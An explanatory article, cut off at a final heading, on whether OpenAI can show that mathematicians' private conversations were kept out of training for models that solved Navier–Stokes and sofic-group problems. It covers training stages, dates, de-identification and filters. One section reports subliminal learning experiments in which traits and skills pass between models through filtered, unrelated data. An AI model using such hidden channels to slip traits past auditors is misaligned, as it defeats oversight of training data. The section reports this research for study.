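# Proving that user conversations were excluded from an AI model's training data

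## Two disputes over private conversations and a company's models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train them partly on usage data, which includes users' messages, the product's answers, and any accompanying feedback and files. Users can often opt out, but they cannot check for themselves what the company did with a particular conversation. Two mathematicians faced this difficulty in the late summer of 2026. Each had spent months developing unpublished ideas with the help of OpenAI's products before OpenAI announced that its own models had solved a famous problem close to his work. Each asked the company whether his conversations had played any part in the solution.

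The better known dispute involves Tristan Buckmaster, who studies the mathematics of fluids at New York University. He had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In early September Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether a new internal model "had been trained on, or had access to" their Codex sessions. According to his account in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the staff told him that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training.

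Judging how close the two pieces of work were requires some mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. A proof of either answer would solve the problem, and a blowup counts even if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which mathematicians call the forced version. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct forced blowups. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on it and applied it to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction.

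### From the first drafts to OpenAI's denial

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarised the pair's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. They had worked for almost a year, making heavy use of Codex and Anthropic's Claude, before a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says the breakthrough was the forced blowup for Euler. A week later the pair had verified it in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically, and they began turning a barely readable machine-written argument into a paper.

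*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the post announcing OpenAI's own result, gives the company's timeline. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they had the new model try all the open ones. OpenAI later concluded that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

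The rumour was badly garbled. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a dated compilation of posts by the people involved, includes an attempt by Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI to find its origin. Glazer found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could trace it to anyone outside the company. He also found that the original rumour was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, which nobody had done. Even a wrong rumour can lead people to start work on a problem. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists is now often enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. The rumour could therefore explain OpenAI's timing without the use of anyone's conversations.

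The run lasted from 1 to 5 September. OpenAI used agents, copies of the model that work in parallel and send one another messages, and gave different groups different versions of the problem, including the forced ones. It also gave them some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on Euler and found a blowup with no outside force, a different theorem from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, proved a forced blowup for Navier–Stokes on 5 September, 88 hours after the launch. Verification in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI replaced the model with a further trained version partway through the run, so the question of what the model had learned from applies to at least two versions.

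Buckmaster had already written to OpenAI on 3 September to correct the rumour. On 6 September he had two calls with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, and asked him about Codex. The two sides disagree about what was said on those calls, chiefly whether Bubeck tried to keep Alpöge's name off a paper. Bubeck denies it, and *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that TNW could not verify either version. The dispute over credit has no bearing on training data, but the exchange about Codex took place in the same private conversations, and Buckmaster is the only source for its exact wording.

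He made that exchange public in a four-page statement posted with the Euler papers. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* dates the statement to Monday 7 September. In it, he said that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether the company had used his data, and he wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

OpenAI's post followed on 8 September. The company wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work "through any means" before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. De-identified data is what remains of a record after the company has removed names and other identifiers and separated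 it from the user's account. At a press briefing the same day, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". His statement covers what the agents received during the run, but not the models' earlier training.

In a post that eChai reproduces, Buckmaster took the date of 28 August as an open admission that OpenAI had used training data from after the pair's result. That does not follow, because 28 August was the date of the training, and a training run that starts then can draw entirely on text collected months before. A cutoff date for the data would have answered his objection, but OpenAI's post did not give one.

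By the evening of Wednesday 9 September, OpenAI had taken a firmer position. In a statement to the New York Times, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the company said it was "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had influenced the system "in any way, including training". That period, which began about 9 July, includes the August breakthrough, when the drafts were most valuable, but leaves out most of a year of earlier drafts. Buckmaster described those earlier months as slow, but the pair spent them working through the literature and improving preliminary results using their chosen approach.

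The two statements can both be true if the older drafts are what OpenAI could not rule out. The second statement does not explain its time window. A cutoff date would produce such a window, and so might a delay between collecting conversations and training on them, or a check of Buckmaster's account. Each explanation would leave different evidence, but the published wording is consistent with all three.

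OpenAI maintained that the proofs "differ significantly", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Scientific American reported that the Euler results were reached by quite different means, but that OpenAI's route to Navier–Stokes followed a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. After a first look, Alpöge thought the proof was closer to another Euler argument that he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had published. That resemblance would be suggestive if it extended to details found nowhere else. But the general method comes from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and any model trained on the mathematical literature could have learned it there, so similarity between the proofs cannot settle where the ideas came from.

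### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

The second case began before the first but became public after it. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that the work came from an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. One of the results was the first known non-sofic group.

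In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A countable group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table with arbitrarily small error. For about 27 years, nobody knew whether every countable group was sofic.

OpenAI acknowledged that the result drew heavily on earlier work by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. Thom and a Dresden colleague had also spent the months before the announcement discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Shortly after the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher. In the email, which The CyberSec Guru's *Did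 OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes at length, he asked whether the discussions were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke's one-line answer, as Thom quotes it, was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

Thom published his own correspondence after reading in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes post that the company could not rule out a contribution from Buckmaster's de-identified data. He had asked about both training and access, and the flat denial he received now seemed to him to have addressed only access. He called the denial unjustifiably broad, materially misleading and, in hindsight, "plainly dishonest".

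That accusation concerns the answer. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom does not claim to have proof that OpenAI trained on his chats. He wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial, including the privacy settings in force on his account, the datasets and model versions behind the result, what OpenAI means by de-identified data derived from usage, and whether anyone checked his account before Sellke replied. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September.

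His suspicion started with the proof's approach. He did not consider the approach he had developed with Kun the main line of attack on the problem, and he thought methods based on quantum games were more promising, so OpenAI's "detailed command of our techniques" struck him. This is weaker evidence than it may appear. Kun and Thom had published their approach, and Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, argued to Scientific American that two earlier papers had already shown the problem was not at a standstill. A human specialist also has more reason to avoid an unfashionable approach than a model that can try many with little effort. A step found only in the private chats and the proof would be much stronger evidence, but Thom's quoted posts do not identify one.

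Thom did not switch off training on his conversations until 29 June, about a month before the announcement. OpenAI's ordinary terms allowed it to use his earlier conversations, so a finding that it had trained on them would contradict Sellke's email but would not necessarily mean the company had broken any rule.

### How a model is trained, and where conversations can enter

A company trains a language model in stages, and usage data can enter each stage in a different form. In the first stage, pretraining, the company gives the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text. If that text includes a conversation, the training teaches the model to reproduce the user's own words. This is the clearest case of direct inclusion, which means that the text itself, masked or not, is among the training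 examples.

A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use because it continues documents instead of following instructions. Calvin University's course notes, *Training Pipeline*, describe how the model is then trained on curated examples of conversation, and after that on people's feedback about what it writes. The curated examples may be real chats, or they may be another model's answers to real users' questions. Training on those answers is derived inclusion, the use of something made from a user's text, because the questions shaped the training data even if they never appear in it.

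Feedback works through comparison. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a person ranks them. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. Where the person preferred answer A to answer B, training reduces

−log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the score of A rises above the score of B. The main model then learns to write answers that score well. A book excerpt from the publisher O'Reilly gives the scale for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the company obtained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. A user's rating of a reply can feed the same machinery. What reaches the main model by this path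 is a preference for some kinds of answer over others, and the conversation that produced it may leave no recognisable phrase behind.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics. The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* describes it as learning through extensive trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Proofs suit this method well because a program such as Lean can check them. A company could take a lemma from a user's coding session, set it as a problem, and train only on the model's own attempts to prove it. Research mathematicians may find this the most sensitive use of their conversations, because choosing the right lemma is often most of the work.

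None of these stages involves looking anything up. A finished model that consults stored conversations while it works has run-time access to them. A company can deny such access without saying anything about training, as in the remark that the model "did not look up user data."

OpenAI has not disclosed in any detail which of the training routes it uses for customers' conversations. Willison once asked an OpenAI employee how the company stops a model from repeating one user's secrets to another. The employee told him that the company takes great care over this, but not what it does. He now asks a new version of the question: if he used ChatGPT to solve part of a Millennium problem, what are the chances that his work would help a later model solve it for someone else?

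### The rules for consumer and business accounts

How OpenAI may use a conversation depends first on the type of account. According to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of summer 2026, the company may train on content from individual users of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it". The phrase "further training" suggests the later stages of training rather than pretraining, but a single adjective is weak evidence.

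A user can opt out through a privacy portal or in the product's settings, after which "new conversations will not be used to train our models". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) confirms that opting out does not remove earlier eligible chats. A user who wants to keep a single conversation out of training can use Temporary Chat, which OpenAI also excludes from the user's history.

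Opting out of training has an exception that users can easily trigger by accident. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A mathematician who marks a wrong lemma as unhelpful could, in principle, allow OpenAI to train on the whole draft.

Codex works inside a project, with its files and tools, and OpenAI has a separate setting for training on these "full environments". Changing the settings in ChatGPT or the privacy portal does not affect it. A researcher could therefore opt out of training on conversations but still have the Codex setting on while working in a folder that contains drafts.

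OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (the service through which programmers connect their own software to the models) unless the organisation explicitly opts in. An API customer can do so, for instance, by sending feedback from OpenAI's testing page.

Other companies also treat personal and business accounts differently. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to let it train on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts unless the user declined. The change did not apply to business customers. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini app let it use personal chats to improve its models while the user's activity setting was on, with separate protections for organisations on its Workspace plans.

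Under these rules, the first facts to establish in either dispute are the type of account and its settings. For Thom there is at least the date of 29 June. Buckmaster mentions in his statement that he paid OpenAI's bills out of his research funds, but not which plan he was on or how he had configured Codex. OpenAI's terms would have barred it from training on the drafts if he was on a business plan with the default in place, but allowed it if he was on a personal plan and had switched nothing off.

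## Four things "excluded" can mean

Account settings limit what a company may do with a conversation, but they do not show what it did. A company that says it excluded a conversation from a model could mean any of four things. In order of rising strength, they are:

1. No run-time access: neither the finished model nor its operators looked up the text while working on the task.
2. No direct inclusion: the text itself, masked or not, was not among the training examples.
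3. No derived inclusion: the company did not train on anything made from the text, such as a summary, a rating or another model's output.
4. No influence: the model is the one that the same training would have produced without the text.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose a mathematician pastes a lemma into a chatbot in May, the company trains on the conversation in June, and in September the new model uses the lemma to solve a problem. Nobody looked anything up in September, because the model had already learned the lemma.

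A company can also exclude users' own words from its training data but still train on material derived from them. For example, it might have an older model turn the conversation into ten exercises, then train on those. A search of the training data for the mathematician's sentences would find nothing.

The difference between the third claim and the fourth is less obvious. During training, a company saves several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keeps the one that does best on a test. If the test consists of users' conversations, those conversations help determine which checkpoint the company keeps, even if the model was never trained on them or on anything made from them.

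A model can look up a text it never trained on, so a company that wants to deny every use of the text has to deny separately that the model has access to it.

### Defining influence

Let *D* be the training data, *x* the text, and *A* the training procedure, so that *A*(*D*) is the finished model. The influence of *x* is the difference between *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D* ∖ {*x*}), the model that the same procedure produces from the same data without *x*. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. "No influence" therefore has to be a statement about probabilities. For every set *S* of possible models,

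Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ {*x*}) ∈ *S*].

If *x* is in *D*, this almost never holds exactly, because nearly every example moves the weights a little. Differential privacy, a way of adding noise during training, can limit the difference in advance. But what Buckmaster or Thom would most want to know is narrower, namely how much *x* changed the chance of solving a particular problem *q*:

Δ = Pr[*A*(*D*) solves *q*] − Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ {*x*}) solves *q*].

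Measuring Δ directly would require training the model many times with the text and many times without it, which is far too expensive for a leading model.

The formula also misses indirect influence. If the company trained on ten exercises made from *x* but not on *x* itself, then *D* ∖ {*x*} is just *D*, and the influence comes out as zero. To avoid this, "without *x*" has to mean that the text was missing from the start. Let *U* be all the usage data the company holds, and *P* the process that turns it into training data. The right comparison is between *A*(*P*(*U*)) and *A*(*P*(*U* ∖ {*x*})), because removing *x* from *U* also removes the exercises made from it.

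### What OpenAI's two statements cover

OpenAI's post of 8 September makes the first claim and leaves the other three open. "Accessed" describes looking something up, and "in order to solve this problem" links that to the run in early September. A July training job that used the pair's sessions would not count, since nobody would have started it to solve Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also wrote that its researchers and agents did not "see" the pair's work through any means. That cannot cover training either, because the company then acknowledged that de-identified data from the pair's usage might have improved its models. The phrase "derived from their usage" could cover masked text, a summary or a rating, and "our models" could include earlier models that the new one was built on.

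An outsider could check part of the access claim. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. The prompts would show what the researchers told the agents, but the agents could also run code and read a cached copy of the internet. A full check would need a log of the pages and files the agents opened.

The statement of 9 September makes the fourth claim, since it denies that the prompts influenced the system "in any way, including training". But it covers only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's, and only Codex, not ChatGPT. Taken literally, "prompts" are what the user types, not the model's replies, the files in the project or any feedback. In a long session with a coding assistant, the cleanest version of a proof may well be in a reply. The spokesperson may have been using "prompts" loosely for whole sessions, but OpenAI's help page has broader terms, such as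 "inputs or outputs" and "the entire conversation", and either would have removed the doubt.

"The system" is also vague. In its post, OpenAI used the term for the coordinated agents and the internal model behind them. The project also relied on Codex, which consolidated the groups' findings, and on GPT‑6 Astra, which formalized the proof in Lean. If either had been trained on the pair's drafts, the drafts could have influenced the project even if the internal model had not been trained on them.

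The statement also has a time limit. OpenAI gave the same sentence to the Australian broadcaster ABC, and a Mastodon user posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about all the earlier work and how the company could now be categorical about something it had been unable to rule out. The second objection has an answer if only the older drafts were in doubt, but the first still stands. If OpenAI trained an earlier model in the spring on drafts from the winter, and the new model inherited that model's weights, the statement would not cover that use of the drafts.

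A search of the training data could justify saying that OpenAI had found nothing, but "impossible" needs a stronger basis. One possible basis is an enterprise agreement, though Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* found it unclear whether Buckmaster had one. An agreement in force all year would normally have supported a denial covering the whole year, so the denial's two-month limit fits better with an argument based on dates.

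### The argument from dates

If a company finalized its training data before a conversation took place, the data cannot contain the conversation or any later summary or rating of it. The argument also covers the fourth claim, because a conversation cannot have changed a model if it took place after the company settled everything that went into that model. The argument does not require measuring influence or searching for paraphrases, but it rests on four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

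First, the company has to date the conversation. Its servers will have recorded when the user sent each message, but for research, the relevant date is when the idea first appeared. Some of the steps leading to Buckmaster and Alpöge's August breakthrough may be in drafts from months earlier.

The company must then show that it froze the data on a known earlier date and added nothing afterwards. Its own word is weak evidence, since it could have changed a file or the file's date. A commitment would be much better evidence. This is a short code, published when the company froze the data, that ties it to the dataset's exact contents.

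The third premise is that the same holds for every other stage of training, including that of any earlier model the new one was built from. The fourth is that the model with these records is the one that did the work. Both are difficult to establish here, because OpenAI was still training the model when it started the run and moved the agents to a version with further training partway through. OpenAI would have to identify both checkpoints and date everything used in training between them.

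Reinforcement learning complicates the third premise further. The model produces new attempts throughout this stage and is trained on them, so there is no single file to freeze. Instead, everything the company supplies must predate the conversation, including the problems, the programs or reward models that mark the attempts, and any human feedback. Nothing public indicates that staff added new problems on fluid equations in late August, for example, but the original dataset's freeze date would not rule that out.

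Sources also disagree about what happened on 28 August. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI deployed about 10,000 agents that day and had the solution within 88 hours. OpenAI says that training began on 28 August and the agents started on 1 September. The 88-hour figure fits OpenAI's dates, because a run of three days and sixteen hours starting on 28 August would have ended by 1 September, not on 5 September.

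Even if training began on 28 August, OpenAI most likely started with an existing model and trained it further. Its researchers had already seen a "step change" in performance by 1 September, and training a large model from nothing normally takes far longer than four days. In its post, OpenAI does not identify the existing model or date its data.

The two-month window in the denial begins about seven weeks before the reported start of training. A data freeze around then would be normal, since a company needs time to clean and prepare its data. But the denial is true of the whole system only if the further trained version also used nothing from Buckmaster's later sessions.

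Thom's case would need different dates. For conversations begun after he opted out in June, OpenAI can point to the setting, and for earlier ones it would need a freeze date that precedes them. OpenAI's promise to people who opt out covers only "new conversations", so it is unclear what happens when a user returns to an old one, such as a thread that a mathematician keeps going for months.

### Ratings, rewritten text and other models' output

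Where the dates do not help, the company has to address derived inclusion, and the routes differ greatly in how much information they can convey. A thumbs up or thumbs down holds at most one bit, so a single rating cannot convey a lemma. Under OpenAI's terms, however, that rating can bring the whole conversation into training.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, can carry far more of a conversation. An older model could restate a user's argument in new words, or turn it into a worked problem with a solution, while keeping every mathematical step.

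A third route is distillation, in which a company trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher trained on a user's draft and the company later uses it to generate a thousand solutions in the same field. Some of those solutions may use the draft's method, even though the student's training data would contain neither the draft nor anything the company deliberately made from it. To rule out this route, the company has to know the student's lineage, which is what the teacher trained on and what the teacher's own teachers trained on.

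### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing anything related to the excluded text from the teacher's output is not always enough, as experiments on subliminal learning show. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) sets out the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a student on the rest. Afterwards, the student often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

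In the original experiments this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, and failed when, for example, the teacher was GPT‑4.1 and the student a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher then move a small distance δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by approximately *J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

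δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Later experiments suggest that a shared base model strengthens the transfer but isn't strictly required. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A student built from the same model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

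Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student models had in common, using small open models from the Pythia family. They counted how often a student came to favour the target animal more than any student in a control group did. With identical models, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. With the same starting weights but a different order of pretraining data, it happened in 47% of runs, with a median gain of 6 points. When both the weights and the order differed, the figures were 19% and less than one point. One possible explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model.

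Tang and colleagues also removed the teacher's text. The student wrote its own continuations of ordinary documents, which were screened for the animal and related words, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The student still picked up the teacher's preference. An auditor who read all of that training text would find nothing the teacher had written.

Experiments on skills are more relevant to mathematics than experiments on a liking for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that could not have been in any model's training data. The teacher then generated 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions, from which the researchers removed digits and task-related words. After training on this material,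 a student from the same base model explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to do this, and explained none of the variation when trained on the text alone. Letter counting transferred more easily. Training on 11,000 unrelated answers, without the probabilities, raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

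Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, and they found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding prompt. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standing instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. The disagreement matters because companies commonly train all the weights when they build a major model.

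None of these experiments passed on a theorem or a proof. The students picked up a preference, a habit or part of a skill, all much less specific than a hundred-page proof. For the mathematicians' disputes, a teacher that writes openly about mathematics is the more plausible route. Still, the experiments undermine a claim of no influence that relies on filtering the teacher's output. They are most relevant within a single company, where teacher and student are likely to share a base model because one model often descends from another.

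### Copies outside the user's account

So far *x* has been a single record in one user's account, but copies of it may exist elsewhere. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link, and Google indexed many of the shared pages. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a collection that a researcher scraped, which included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found shared conversations from several companies' chatbots on the Internet Archive.

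A company that gathers web pages for pretraining could collect such a copy without accessing the user's account. The text would then be in the training data even though the opt-out had worked as described. A model could also read a copy on the web at run time, since OpenAI's agents could read a cached version of the internet. No public evidence suggests that Buckmaster's or Thom's conversations leaked in this way, but a search limited to their accounts could not rule it out.

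The same draft could be excluded in one conversation and eligible for training in another, because a co-author, referee or student may paste it into an account with different settings. Eligibility can also depend on how the text enters the conversation. Anthropic leaves the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive out of the data it may use to improve its models, but it may include text that a user copies from there into the conversation.

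In Buckmaster's case, the obvious second source is Alpöge, whose sessions the statement of 9 September does not mention. The pair also used Claude, so another company may hold much of the same material. Thom's Dresden colleague took part in the discussions with ChatGPT. If any of those discussions took place in the colleague's account, Thom's June opt-out did not cover them.

Duplicates also distort the measure of influence. If the training data contains two copies of a draft, removing one changes the model very little, because the model can still learn the same argument from the other. Each copy then appears to have almost no influence, although together they may have a great deal. The comparison should therefore remove a whole set *X*, containing the draft and all its copies and close paraphrases, and a company claiming exclusion has to say how it decided what belongs in that set. This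 has become harder to decide since the pair posted their Euler papers on 7 September, because any model trained on newer web pages can learn the argument from the published version. For those models, only details that the papers left out could be evidence of training on the private drafts.

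## De-identification and the lost link to the user

OpenAI's post of 8 September left open the possibility that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Companies use "de-identified" for records treated in different ways. Some treatments let a company find a user's records again, while others deliberately prevent it.

### One conversation, treated four ways

Suppose that a mathematician called Mara Lindqvist writes to a chatbot from account 58213:

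"I'm Mara Lindqvist, mara@example.org. My student Jonas and I want to replace the fixed cutoff in Lemma 4 with one that shrinks like √(T − t). Does the error term stay bounded?"

| Treatment | What the company stores | What still leads back to her |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Account 58213: "I'm PERSON, EMAIL. My student PERSON and I want to replace the fixed cutoff in Lemma 4…" | The account number |
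| Pseudonymising | User K7: "I'm K7, E7. My student K8 and I want to replace the fixed cutoff in Lemma 4…" | A separate table that matches K7 to account 58213 |
| Unlinking | The masked message, with no account number, code or table | The mathematics, to someone who recognises it |
| Anonymising | "A user asked whether an error term stays bounded" | Nothing that anyone could reasonably use |

Masking replaces the identifiers in a text with labels, but the record can stay attached to the account. Pseudonymising replaces identifiers with codes, so that a code such as K7 refers to the same person in every conversation. The company stores the key separately. Unlinking destroys the connection between the record and the account.

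Whatever technique is used, a record is anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out whom it concerns, even by combining it with other information. Data protection law has its own tests for this. Lindqvist's unlinked message might not qualify, because a colleague who knew what she was working on could recognise Lemma 4. To be sure the message was anonymous, the company might have to reduce it to a description too vague to be useful for training.

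OpenAI (2025) describes both masking and unlinking in an overview of consumer privacy, which states that before using ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, the company disassociates them from accounts by "separating and filtering identifying information". This wording leaves open whether the company destroys every key or stores one elsewhere. If it stores one, the records are only pseudonymised, and the company could still look up a particular user's conversations.

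### How Privacy Filter finds personal information

For the masking, OpenAI developed Privacy Filter, a small language model that finds personal information in text. OpenAI (2026) released a version that anyone can download, with a model card that describes how the model works and how well it performs.

The filter first divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it calculates 33 scores, one for every label the token could have. One label means "not personal". The other 32 come from eight categories:

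- names of private people, including usernames
- addresses and other specific locations
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web addresses, including IP addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, meaning passwords, API keys and other credentials

Each category has four labels, because a token can begin an item, continue it, end it or be the whole item. The filter scores each token using up to 128 tokens on either side, so both "call me at" before a number and "is my landline" after it can affect the score.

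Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately could leave an item half masked. Suppose the filter splits "Mara Lindqvist" into "Mara", "Lind" and "qvist", and the best individual labels are "begins a name", "not personal" and "ends a name". Masking on that basis would leave "Lind" in the text. The filter therefore scores whole sequences of labels, a step called span decoding. Leaving aside the terms for the start and end of the text, it looks for the labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ that maximise

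Σ *s*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ *a*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ(*y*ₜ) is the score of label *y*ₜ for token *t*, and *a* is the score for moving from one label to the next. The filter rules out invalid moves, such as going straight from the beginning of a name to "not personal". In the example, it would have to label all three pieces as one name or choose another valid sequence.

A text of *n* tokens has 33ⁿ possible label sequences, too many to compare one by one. The filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the text once and, for each label, keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in it.

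An operator can adjust the scores for moving between labels to make the filter mark items more readily. This catches more personal information but also more harmless text. The filter only marks items, so other software has to delete them, mask them, replace them with codes or send them to a person for review.

OpenAI's announcement shows the filter applied to a sample email. The filter replaces the names, email address, phone number and project file number. It also masks the date of a product launch, although a launch date doesn't identify a private person under the model card's definition. The rest of the email remains, including the plan to revise a timeline for the second quarter.

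### What 98% recall leaves in the data

Recall is the share of personal information the filter finds, and precision is the share of the text it marks that is personal. On PII‑Masking‑300k, a large multilingual benchmark of artificial texts, OpenAI measured 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision. After correcting errors in the benchmark's labels, it measured 98.1% recall and 96.8% precision.

The 98% figure is the share of identifier tokens the filter catches, so the number of identifiers it misses depends on how the missed tokens are distributed. If a million identifiers were each five tokens long, the filter would miss 100,000 of the five million tokens. Those could make up 20,000 complete identifiers, or they could be one token from each of 100,000 identifiers. A leftover token could be a comma from an address or most of a rare surname.

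Long conversations give the filter more chances to fail. If a conversation contains 30 identifiers, and each has an independent 98% chance of being caught, the filter catches all of them in about 55% of such conversations. Misses probably cluster, because a filter that fails to recognise an unusual name once is likely to fail again. That would leave more conversations fully masked, but would repeatedly expose people with unusual names. The model card lists uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions among the things the filter can miss.

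The benchmark result may not hold for real chats. OpenAI excluded any benchmark category that the filter has no label for, so the 98% recall covers only the kinds of information the filter is meant to find. OpenAI also tested the filter on SPY, a collection of artificial legal questions and medical consultations, and recall fell to 79.5%. If that rate held for whole identifiers, the filter would miss about 205,000 in every million. Further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised recall to 96.0%, so much of the loss came from unfamiliar material.

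The filter's recall also depends heavily on context. In another of OpenAI's tests, recall was 86.3% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the item, 70.5% when it came after, and 58.4% when the item stood alone. For addresses standing alone, it was 21.4%. People often paste addresses, tables and logs into a chatbot without explaining them, and the lower figures may better reflect the filter's recall in those cases.

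OpenAI's internal version of the filter has had further training, so the published scores may understate its performance. However, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the company acknowledged sensitive information can still get past its safeguards and reach the contractors who review chats.

A conversation can also be sensitive without containing anything that fits the eight categories. When Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, nearly half said they had discussed health topics with it, and more than a third said they had discussed their finances. The filter would mask an account number, but none of its categories covers a diagnosis or a debt.

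OpenAI warned in its announcement that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool", and in the model card it advised against basing a "blanket anonymization claim" on the filter.

### A perfect filter would keep the lemma

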